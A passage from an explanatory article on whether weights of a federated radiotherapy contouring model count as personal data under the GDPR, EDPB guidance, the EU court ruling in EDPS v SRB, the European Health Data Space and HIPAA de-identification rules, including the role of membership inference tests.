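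The hospital has to supply evidence that its measures worked. The Board lists differential privacy, measures against overfitting, and tests for membership inference and reconstruction. It also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. If the documents don't convince an authority, it can find that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

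The opinion guides the authorities and isn't legislation. It doesn't analyse the special rules for health data, and it focuses on the trained model, not on the updates that hospitals exchange during training. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's privacy authority, advises against assuming that those updates are anonymous and recommends assessing them case by case when the system is first designed. It also says that rebuilding the original data will be difficult, and in most cases may not be possible.

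#### How capable is the attacker?

The result of a re-identification test depends heavily on which attacker an authority assumes. According to the Swedish inquiry, there are no general guidelines for testing whether someone could be re-identified. It describes one method, the motivated intruder test, in which a reasonably competent person without specialist knowledge tries to identify people from public sources without breaking the law.

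The heart failure model might have passed that test, because the attacks that worried IMY required an expert and access to another provider's patient data. But a partner hospital has the data and often the expertise. Requiring expertise also offers less protection than it did in 2023, because AI agents can now carry out a prescribed membership test for a few dollars.

### Applying the test to a contouring model

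A hospital can cite some good evidence that its contouring model is anonymous. Nobody has demonstrated recovering a scan from a finished 3D contouring network trained on hundreds of patients. The ratio the Board mentions also helps, because a network of typical size has too few weights to store exact copies of that many scans.

Membership tests are also of limited use to outsiders, who would normally need a scan of the patient to run them. A planning scan often already shows the tumour, so the test would mainly reveal that one of the participating hospitals treated the patient.

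Most of the evidence on the other side comes from the same membership tests, which have worked on finished U-Nets and on individual hospitals' updates. If a test also worked with a different scan of the patient that doesn't show the tumour, a positive result could reveal the diagnosis to an attacker.

The Board requires the risk to be insignificant for *every* person, so average results are misleading. Suppose a test identifies one of 220 patients with certainty and guesses on the other 219. Its AUC would be about 0.502, which looks like chance, but the model would still expose that one patient, who could be a child with unusual anatomy. Hospitals therefore need to look for the most exposed patients as well as report an average.

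A small hospital's unprotected updates are the hardest to defend as anonymous, especially if a partner runs the server. The hospital would do better to treat them as personal data and find a legal basis for sending them. Secure aggregation among many hospitals would strengthen the argument that they are anonymous, but the finished model would still need its own assessment.

A model trained on thousands of ordinary scans and used only inside hospitals is much easier to defend as anonymous than published weights trained on scans of a rare cancer. A hospital would need convincing results from leakage tests before publishing those weights.

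### Does it matter who receives the weights?

The same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had sent comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors to a consultancy, with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned.

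The sender still has duties when the recipient can't identify anyone. One is to tell people who will receive their data, and the court assessed that duty from the sender's point of view at the time it collected the data. A hospital that still holds the scans can connect its weights to its patients more easily than anyone else, so it may have to inform them about the exchange even if the recipient can't make that connection.

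For a software company with no patient records, the weights might therefore not be personal data. A neighbouring hospital is in a different position because children with rare cancers often move between hospitals for surgery, radiotherapy and follow-up, so it may have scans of the patients it could test for. A hospital that publishes the weights has to consider both kinds of recipient.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Even then, it would make little difference for a partner that has its own scans of the same patients.

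### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, will let researchers and companies apply for permits to use health data held across the EU. Most of the rules on this reuse apply from March 2029. Permit holders will work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they may download only non-personal data.

Whether a model can leave the system will then depend on the legal status of its weights. Federated learning between several of these environments would raise the question in every round, because each update would have to leave its environment. A project with 200 exchanges couldn't realistically stop for a legal review each time. Its organisers would need advance approval for a method that protects all the updates, or an arrangement that keeps the exchanges inside the controlled systems.

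### De-identification in the United States

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, restricts how hospitals and insurers use and disclose identifiable health information. Its Privacy Rule offers two ways to show that information no longer identifies anyone.

The first route is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and record numbers. A file of weights has no fields for these details, but the list also includes any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also not actually know that the remaining information could identify a patient, so a hospital whose own tests had revealed participants would find it hard to rely on this route. The list was designed for records and doesn't cover what someone could calculate from a model.

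The second method suits weights better. A qualified expert must determine that there is only a very small risk that an expected recipient could identify a patient from the weights, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. This is close to the European test, and the same attack results would be relevant. The rule sets no number for "very small", so two experts could disagree about the same model.

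### Approval, purpose and expiry

Even if the weights are anonymous, the scans used to train them are not, and keeping the scans in the hospital doesn't give it permission to use them for a new purpose. According to the European Union briefing, a hospital that trains a model locally must still have a legal basis, be open with patients, use no more data than necessary, and keep the data adequately secure.

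The purpose also limits what the partners can do later. The EDPB expects organisations to explain what kind of model they are developing and what it should do, and to mention any plans to use it for research or commercial purposes, including selling it. If a hospital gets approval to improve its own radiotherapy planning and later wants to help a company train a product, it needs to check whether the approval covers that.

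A hospital that adopts a model still containing personal data should also check that its developers trained it lawfully, and look more closely when the risks to patients are higher. If the developers broke the law but then made the model truly anonymous, the Board considers that the breach should not affect the model's later use.

Approvals can also expire. Permits under the European Health Data Space last at most ten years and can be extended once. In the US, a patient's written authorisation must state when it ends, though for research it may run until the study finishes or have no end date. A project that retrains its model every year therefore needs to check which patients' scans it may still use.

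Deleting a scan when permission ends doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The hospital can keep using the weights if they are anonymous. If they are personal data, it needs a legal basis to keep them and may have to retrain the model without that patient's data. Partners would then have to replace their copies.
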